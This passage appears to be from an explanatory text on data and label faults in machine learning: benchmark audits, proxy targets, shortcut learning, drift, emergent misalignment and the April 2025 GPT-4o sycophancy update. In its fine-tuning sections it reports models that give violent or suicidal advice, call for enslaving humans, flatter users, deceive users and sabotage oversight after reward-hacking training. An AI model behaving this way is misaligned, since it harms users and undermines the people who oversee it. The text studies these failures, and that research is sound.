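SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 coding problems from 12 open-source Python projects. When OpenAI created it in 2024, three experts reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

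The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that enforced details the problem didn't require. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description hadn't mentioned. For example, one description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three.

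The 59.4% is a share of only the problems that a model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room to measure further improvement.

Flawed tests can also rank a worse programmer above a better one, because they favour a model whose training data included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that wasn't in the task description, but the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. This is a form of leakage, which a later section covers.

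OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the true share could be higher.

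The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, which is more than these results would suggest. In 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers said the main problem was lenient tests, which make a task easier to pass. Another 25% or so of the benchmark had problems that might make a sound solution fail, so a model that passed all the other tasks but none of these would score about 75%. The best models must therefore have passed some of the tasks that the engineers considered unfair. The models may have guessed the unstated requirements from the surrounding code or remembered the original fixes, or the engineers may have been too strict.

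OpenAI has a commercial interest in blaming benchmarks when its models fail. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, also marks it as "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### When the label records the wrong thing

A model can learn the wrong task even when every label is accurate. Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they train on a proxy, something easier to measure that usually correlates with it.

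US health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used tool through the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The tool automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration.

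Patients with the same score should have been about equally ill, but at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

The software predicted the cost of care rather than illness. Cost seems a sensible proxy because sick people usually cost more to treat, but it also depends on how much care people get. The hospital's yearly averages, which Obermeyer and colleagues report, show the difference:

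| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Cost of care | $8,442 | $7,540 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.31 | 4.94 |
| Emergency visits | 0.35 | 0.19 |

This is about $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients. The comparison is rough because some conditions are more serious than others, but it shows how a model could predict cost perfectly and still give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill white patient.

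Testing the model against recorded costs wouldn't necessarily reveal this. The study's criterion for bias was whether Black and white patients with the same score had the same average outcome:

average outcome at score R among Black patients = average outcome at score R among white patients

A model can satisfy this equation for cost but violate it for illness, so someone has to decide which outcome matters before the test can help.

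To measure the effect on patients, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the next pair to be swapped was equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5% of the group. The simulation changed the selection by hand, so it doesn't measure how many Black patients a retrained model would select.

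Training the model on a measure of illness instead, such as the number of active chronic conditions, would remove the direct link to spending, but a count of diagnoses is also a proxy. A condition usually enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who see doctors less often look healthier than they are. If this affected Black patients more, the true gap was larger than the study measured, and a model trained on diagnoses would keep part of that gap. Blood tests and similar measurements depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they are in the record only if somebody ordered them.

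Language model developers have a similar problem when they use human approval as a proxy for a good answer (see the next section).

### When X-ray models recognise the hospital

Hospital data contain shortcuts that are much harder to see than the one in the previous section, where photographs showed waterbirds on water and the background predicted the bird.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained models on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used 3,807 X-rays from Indiana as an outside test. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones.

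A model trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both sources combined. Oddly, its AUC was lower on images from either source alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

AUC compares pairs of sick and healthy patients and measures how often the model ranks the sick one higher. Most of the pneumonia cases in the mixed test came from Mount Sinai and most of the healthy patients came from the NIH, so roughly 73% of the pairs consisted of a sick Mount Sinai patient and a healthy NIH patient. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. When the team ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, the AUC was 0.861.

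A model trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from identified the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right. But removing the tokens wouldn't have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% confidence.

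At Indiana, the joint model's AUC fell to 0.815. With the threshold set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, it wrongly flagged 29% of the patients without pneumonia in the mixed test and 77% of those at Indiana.

These hospitals differ in many ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the sources.

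| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the models did on the familiar sources. When the hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the shortcut was useless, and the models did about as well in Indiana as on the familiar sources. The rise in the middle column is strong evidence that the models used the shortcut. The fall in the last column is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error are wide (0.552 to 0.730 for the top row and 0.645 to 0.819 for the middle row).

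Although the pooled test score was misleading, training on data from several hospitals may still have produced the best of the three models. In the original data, the joint model's AUC at Indiana was slightly higher than that of either single-source model, although the margins again overlap.

In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported a similar problem with models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The models did much worse on images from hospitals that were not in their training data.

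### Underspecification

A model can learn a shortcut because doing so improves its training score. In other cases, the useful signal and the shortcut fit the training data equally well, and nothing in training determines which one the model will use.

Suppose a model scores an X-ray with two numbers, one for signs of disease in the lung and one for a mark left by the scanner:

score = a × disease sign + b × scanner mark

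If the two numbers are always equal in the training data, every choice of a and b that adds up to 1 gives the same scores. A model with a = 1 and b = 0 would have the same training loss and test accuracy as one with a = 0 and b = 1. At a hospital where the scanner mark is unrelated to disease, the first model would work as before, but the second would do no better than chance.

In a 2020 paper, D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in the random numbers used to set up training. The models had very similar scores on ordinary tests but performed differently on tests designed to resemble new conditions. The paper brought wide attention to the term for this problem, underspecification.

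Underspecification means that how a model with a given test score behaves in use depends partly on chance. If a company retrains a model with the same code and data and gets the same accuracy, the new model may still behave differently. More test cases from the same source won't reveal the difference, since the two models in the example agree on all of them.

Tests on data from other sites help because they contain cases in which the signal and the shortcut lead to different predictions. Developers can train several versions and compare them at a hospital that supplied no training data. They then need another site for the final estimate, because the best version may have scored well at the first by chance. The sites also have to be large enough, since with only Indiana's 39 pneumonia cases, most differences between versions would be hard to tell from chance.

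External tests still miss any shortcut that exists everywhere, such as the chest drains in the previous section's X-rays of collapsed lungs. Zech and colleagues point out that a model relying on such a common medical practice might do well at every hospital in the study and still fail in an emergency department, where patients haven't been treated yet. Finding such a shortcut requires testing the model on the patients it is intended for.

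### Does scale cure these faults?

Training larger models on more data may reduce the effect of random label errors, but it won't correct a mistake that every labeller makes. When errors are independent, collecting 100 times as many examples makes an average about ten times more precise. But if every labeller calls coyotes dogs, the additional labels will repeat that error.

More data can also stop a model from relying on a shortcut, depending on whether the new examples include cases in which the shortcut fails. A model trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from a thousand hospitals would gain little from recognising the hospital if pneumonia rates were similar at all of them, but if the rates were very different, it could learn to recognise more hospitals and use them as shortcuts.

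Using a larger model and more data helps least when the model is trained to predict the wrong thing. A larger model trained on the bills of more patients would predict cost more accurately, but cost would still be an imperfect measure of illness.

It is unclear from the image experiments how far this applies to current systems. The X-ray network had about 7 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, and the comparison between NASNet and ResNet-18 has the selection problem described above. The 2026 benchmark audits are more recent and suggest that very large models still benefit from accidental clues. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions. This shows that the models remember some answers, but the probe didn't measure how much they rely on shortcuts when they do new work.

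Better models make faults in data easier to find. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, AI agents ran the tests, read the surrounding code and studied failed attempts. In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the categories the agents had flagged. OpenAI says that such checks used to be costly or impractical at this scale. Larger models may therefore help more by making data easier to clean than by removing the need to clean it. But an agent can only compare a label with a standard that somebody has given it, so it could check every hospital bill for errors without flagging that bills were the wrong thing to predict.

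### What documentation and experts can catch

Errors in training data often surface long after they would have been easy to fix. In a 2021 study, Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States. They found that 92% had experienced at least one data cascade, their term for a series of later problems caused by an early fault in the data.

Written records of where data came from can stop some cascades early. For X-rays, a useful record would include the hospital, department, scanner and rule for assigning labels. The rule matters because Mount Sinai counted an image as positive if a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the NIH's. Some of the difference between Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2% and the NIH's 1.2% may therefore come from labelling rather than from the patients.

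With little effort, developers can also test how well such records alone predict the label. If the name of the hospital gives an AUC of 0.861, they know before training a model that a high score on the pooled data will be weak evidence that the model has learned the intended task.

But records can leave out details that nobody thought to write down. At Mount Sinai, a model could distinguish with 100% accuracy between X-rays taken with portable scanners on the wards and those taken in the emergency department. The researchers worked out why only after looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8%, so even a model built for one hospital could have learned to use the department to predict pneumonia.

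People who know the field can catch faults that software would miss. A doctor or a hospital accountant could have warned that spending isn't the same as need, if the developers had asked before choosing the target. But expert review is slow and imperfect. The experts who checked ImageNet labels initially disagreed on 23% of the images, and SWE-bench Verified contained at least 82 flawed problems even though three experts had approved each one.

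Reviewing examples one at a time also can't reveal a shortcut. Even if every X-ray in a collection is clear and every diagnosis is correct, a model trained on it can still learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. To find the shortcut, reviewers have to compare how often each label occurs across hospitals, departments and scanners.

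## How flawed examples and rewards change a language model's behaviour

The faults in the previous sections mostly affected the same kinds of cases they occurred in. For example, a model trained on coyotes labelled as dogs gets coyotes wrong. But a fault in a language model's post-training can also change its answers to questions unrelated to the faulty examples.

This can happen because fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters that produce all the model's other answers, while the loss covers only the fine-tuning examples. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on thousands of bad answers about car repair. The model could lower its loss by learning a narrow rule (give bad answers about cars) or a broad one (give bad answers). This is another case of underspecification, because the two rules produce different answers only when somebody asks about something else. Reinforcement learning has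 the same problem, because the reward signal scores only the answers the model gives during training.

### Insecure code and its controls

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment first published in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered, without explanation, with code that contained a security hole. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

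They also asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm, and the team discarded incoherent ones. About 20% of the answers were misaligned. Some gave violent advice, praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The team called this effect emergent misalignment.

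Three control experiments helped to narrow down the cause:

- Models trained on secure answers to programming requests did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but they did not become misaligned in the same broad way.
- Models trained on the same insecure code did not become broadly misaligned if the users in the examples had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching.

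The last control is the most informative because it used the same code and changed only the request. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intent implied by the answers matters more than their content. A helpful assistant might write insecure code for a security class, but an assistant that slips security holes into a customer's program looks malicious.

The effect was stronger in more capable models, with a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. It also appeared in a base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so it doesn't depend on earlier post-training. But that model answered every question with code, which made it hard to tell insecure code from broader misalignment.

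### Wrong advice about health, law and cars

In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported the same effect with ordinary bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one subject made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, and a model fine-tuned on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank.

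Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, so removing only the absurd examples from a dataset may leave most of the problem.

Wang and colleagues tested how much incorrect data it takes to cause misalignment by mixing correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but in the code dataset, it appeared only at 75%. They warn that smaller shares might be enough, because attackers have changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

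They then examined the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks these activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of the 2.1 million features, they tested the 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers, to see whether changing each one changed the model's behaviour.

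In pretraining text, the feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and decreasing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data were wrong, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. A developer could use this as an early warning, but the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, and an unfamiliar fault might involve different features.

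A little further fine-tuning reversed most of the damage. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code. Correct examples from another subject may therefore mostly suppress the broad misalignment while leaving some of the tendency to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels even after 180 training steps.

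### Would accidental errors have the same effect?

These datasets contain far more errors than datasets with ordinary mistakes, and the errors are consistent because a model wrote them on instruction. The test sets in the previous section had an average of at least 3.3% wrong labels, well below the 25% that was enough in the health experiment. People's mistakes are more varied, so a model can't reduce its loss on all of them by learning to be malicious.

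Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on real human errors, including vulnerable functions from public code and incorrect solutions to maths problems. The model gave some misaligned answers, but it also became incoherent. Once the team excluded versions with too many incoherent answers, the misalignment score was below 1% for every dataset. Correct human data had nearly the same effect as incorrect data, and neither activated the toxic persona feature much. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote four of the datasets, the problem shrank. The cause may therefore have been training on text unlike the model's own rather than the errors.

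Betley and colleagues describe this result as broad misalignment that is unusually closely linked to incoherence. Wang and colleagues say it is probably a different effect, and their evidence supports this view better. They don't rule out emergent misalignment from a more clearly malicious human dataset.

Accidental errors could still be consistent if they all came from one source. A developer might generate thousands of answers with a faulty prompt, or use a grader that gives high scores to wrong answers. Wang and colleagues deliberately trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded bad advice or insecure code. The model became broadly misaligned, especially in a version without safety training.

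Researchers also trained models to cheat on real coding problems. This is a more realistic fault because graders often have loopholes. The models scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more likely to deceive users about tools and to sabotage oversight. A developer who relied on the main test would have missed these changes.

### Can developers predict the effect from the data?

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could predict such failures before training. Its benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). Some of the datasets are real post-training collections in which the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples with bad ones.

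In about 22% of the test cases, fine-tuning clearly increased the failure in question. The team deliberately built many of the datasets to cause failures, so this figure does not estimate how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong. The team also measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation.

Leading models were poor forecasters. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% on a set balanced so that guessing would score 50%. A better system used one model to look for harmful patterns in the dataset and another to score them, then combined the scores with failure rates from earlier training runs. It was right 69.7% of the time. Removing the examples it flagged from UltraChat, a real collection of conversations, improved the multiple-choice results in most cases but had no clear benefit in open-ended conversations.

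Some faults may be invisible to anyone reading the data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

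### What replications and critics found

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, excluding items on the subject each model had been trained on. Twelve of the datasets had a benign version with the same prompts but good answers, and models trained on those versions showed almost no increase in misalignment. This is good evidence that the bad answers caused the misalignment, although the team trained each model only once on each dataset.

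The same paper criticises how researchers measure the effect. Most studies use between a handful and about fifty questions, and their results can change substantially with the choice of judge or cut-off. A model that has become less capable can also be mistaken for a malicious one. Two models with the same overall rate may behave very differently, for example if one mostly deceives users and the other mostly gives dangerous advice. The 20% and 50% figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 come from answers to eight particular questions, so they are weak evidence of how often either model would harm a real user.

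Researchers also disagree about the explanation. According to the persona account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including villains. Villains often give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens a villain character, including its other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been well behaved, and a search of a million web documents linked the features to stories about villains and domination. A later OpenAI study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, suggests that some features protect against misalignment, so fine-tuning might also cause harm by weakening them.

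Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The closer it was, the more often the fine-tuned model gave an evil answer, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil answers. They found no general direction of misalignment that worked across fine-tuned models. Betley and colleagues found that the effect grew when test questions had the same format as the training data, which supports this view.

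*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that researchers extracted a persona representation from a model before any harmful fine-tuning, which supports the persona explanation. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a model could have a representation of villains that fine-tuning activates more strongly on familiar-looking questions. But Li and colleagues say the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona, a claim that remains disputed. A third explanation is that the broad rule is easier to learn. Research summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) found that broad misalignment gives a lower loss and is more stable than a solution limited to one task.

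### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can also damage a model when every example is harmless. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on widely used collections of instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 requests that the developers' rules prohibited, and GPT-4 rated how harmful the responses were. The table shows the share that received the worst rating:

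| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as its parameters change, or that examples in which the assistant always complies may push it towards complying with every request. Larger learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) generally made the damage worse, so carelessly chosen settings can weaken a model's refusals even if the data are fine.

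Adding examples of refusals helped only partly. Mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca dataset lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. With 1,000 safety examples the rate was 22.1%, so adding more did not clearly help.

These models are now old, so their rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. Later experiments suggest that losing refusals is a separate problem from emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests didn't become broadly misaligned. A developer who fine-tunes a model therefore has to test both its refusals and its answers to innocent questions.

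Wang and colleagues found that harmless data can also amplify a fault a model already has. They used an internal version of GPT-4o trained to answer every request, which gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before further training. About half of those answers recommended suicide to people who had asked for help with ordinary problems. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data up to tripled the misalignment score, mostly because the model gave more of the same kinds of misaligned answers. The team didn't know whether other models would behave this way.

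### How adding a reward can change the preferred answer

Developers usually combine several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and a signal that is useful alone can cause trouble in combination. Suppose a user asks whether to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. The model produces a candid answer and a flattering one, and two signals score them:

| Signal | Weight | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
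|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Style | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The total reward is the weighted sum:

candid: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

flattering: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

Training makes the candid answer more likely. Now the developer adds a third signal that predicts whether users will click thumbs-up. It gives the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9, and it gets a weight of 0.3. To keep the weights adding up to 1, the developer reduces the other two to 0.49 and 0.21:

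candid: 0.49 × 0.8 + 0.21 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.617

flattering: 0.49 × 0.5 + 0.21 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.662

The flattering answer now wins, although its quality and style scores haven't changed. The switch happens when the new signal's weight passes about 0.23.

Testing each change separately can miss this. If the new thumbs-up signal has a weight of only 0.2, the candid answer still leads by 0.02. Suppose another team changes the style signal so that it gives the flattering answer 0.85 instead of 0.7. Without the thumbs-up signal, the candid answer still leads by 0.105. Each change passes its own test, but with both in place, the flattering answer leads by 0.016.

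### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made it excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

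OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one update. The update that increased sycophancy included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In some cases, OpenAI saw ChatGPT's memory of a user increase sycophancy, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

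OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. It is plausible but hard to check, because neither account gives the reward weights or describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual reviews. It generally did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts, including tests of behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. Safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test. These tests give some users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. But the measures OpenAI uses in them include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Training had rewarded the model for getting this kind of approval, so a good result was weak evidence that the answers were better.

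Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose to release the update, which had good test results, despite these impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers this the biggest mistake. That seems right in hindsight, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so it's hard to know how much weight such a vague warning deserved. A test for sycophancy would have given the testers more specific evidence, and OpenAI had already been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

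The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday 28 April it began rolling back to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

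OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and improve its other tests and A/B experiments.
- It would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version before release.
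- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't announced this one in advance because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle.

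## When the world changes after training

The faults in the previous sections existed when the model was released. A model can also be accurate at release and get worse later because the world changes while its parameters stay the same. Engineers call this change in the world drift. A gun detector may miss more guns after a school replaces its cameras, and a model that predicts house prices may fail when mortgage rates rise.

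### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Training and test data are samples from a joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of an input x and a correct answer y. There are two ways to factor it, with the bar meaning "given":

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Suppose a model diagnoses flu from symptoms. P(x) is how common each set of symptoms is among patients, and P(y | x) is the chance that a patient with those symptoms has flu. P(y) is the share of patients who have flu, and P(x | y) is how common each set of symptoms is among patients with flu, or among those without it.

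- In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. The clinic starts to see more patients with severe coughs, but a patient with a given set of symptoms is as likely to have flu as before.
- In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. More patients have flu in winter, but flu causes the same symptoms as in summer.
- In concept drift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, give the example of research papers with "neural network attack" in the title. These used to be mostly about computer security, but later many of them were about machine learning.

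The categories overlap. Label shift usually changes P(y | x) as well, because a person with a cough is more likely to have flu when flu is common. Label shift is still worth separating from other changes in P(y | x) because it has a simple correction.

Real changes often mix all three. Yao and colleagues mention a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches. It did very well in 2008, but in 2013 it estimated twice the true number of cases. If news reports led healthy people to search for flu, the same number of searches would have meant fewer cases, which is concept drift.

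### The same test for a rarer disease

Label shift makes a medical test's alarms less reliable in the same way that rarer guns did for the gun detector in the first section. Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 10,000 patients:

| | 10% of patients are ill | 1% of patients are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 900 of 1,000 ill patients | 90 of 100 ill patients |
| False alarms | 450 of 9,000 healthy patients | 495 of 9,900 healthy patients |
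| Positive predictive value | 900/1,350 = 67% | 90/585 = 15% |

If the new prevalence is known, a developer can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the correction is:

new odds = old odds × (odds of illness in the new population / odds of illness in the old one)

At 10% prevalence, the odds that an alarm is right are 2 to 1. If prevalence falls to 1%, the odds of illness fall from 1/9 to 1/99, a factor of 11. The odds that an alarm is right fall by the same factor, to 2/11, or a probability of 15%, as in the table.

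The share of patients who test positive also gives an estimate of the prevalence p, without any further diagnoses:

share of positive tests = 0.90 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

If 5.85% of the tests are positive, p is 1%. When the disease is rare, a small error in the specificity changes this estimate a lot. If the specificity were really 94%, 6.84% of tests would be positive at the same prevalence, and the formula, still using 95%, would give 2.2%. Both corrections also assume that the disease looks the same as before. If vaccination makes the symptoms milder, the test may miss more cases, which would bring its sensitivity below 90%.

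### Correcting for a new mix of inputs

Importance weighting is the standard correction for covariate shift. It gives each old example a weight equal to how much more common such inputs have become:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

The weighted average loss on the old examples is then an estimate of the loss in the new conditions:

(1/n) × [w(x₁) × loss on example 1 + … + w(xₙ) × loss on example n]

This works because P(y | x) is the same in both settings, so an old example with input x is as good as a new one. The old data only has too many or too few such examples, and the weights correct for that.

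In the first section's example, a model was right on 96% of daytime images and 50% of night images. Night images made up 2% of the test set and 20% of the footage at the new site, so each night image gets a weight of 0.20/0.02 = 10, and each daytime image gets a weight of 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. The weighted accuracy is 86.8%, so the developer could have predicted the drop from the old test set. Developers can use the same weights in training so that errors on night images count more.

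The method has a cost even when its assumption holds. A few examples with large weights dominate the average, which makes the estimate less precise. A common approximation for the effective number of examples is:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For a test of 1,000 images with 20 taken at night, this gives about 377. If the old data contain no night images, the method can't estimate performance at night, because there is nothing to multiply.

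The weights are also hard to calculate for complex inputs such as photographs, because no two are exactly alike. Engineers often train a second model to distinguish old inputs from new ones and turn its probabilities into weights. If the second model is trained on equal numbers of both, an input it gives a 90% probability of being new gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. At 99% the weight is 99, and at 99.9% it is 999, so a small error in the probability can produce a large error in the weight.

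Importance weighting can't correct concept drift, because the weights depend only on the inputs, and the old labels attached to those inputs are now wrong. Like reweighting rare groups, it also has little effect when used to train large models.

### Sudden, gradual and seasonal change

Drift also varies in speed. The pandemic changed travel, shopping and hospital admissions within weeks, while hairstyles in school photographs change over years. Sudden drift does more damage at first, but people are more likely to notice it.

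When data changes with the seasons, an old model can become accurate again. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, found yearly cycles in the errors of models that predicted flight delays and hospital waiting times, although the data had no obvious seasonal pattern. They also found that a neural network trained on three months of weather data had errors that rose and fell more sharply over the year than those of the same network trained on a full year of data.

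Training data from a longer period covers more of these cycles but also includes more outdated examples. The best length depends on how fast the relationship is changing, which developers usually don't know in advance.

### How fast accuracy falls

Vela and colleagues made one of the broadest attempts to measure decay. They trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, which made 128 combinations. Each simulated deployment trained a model on one year of data and tested it after a randomly chosen delay. They measured decay as a ratio:

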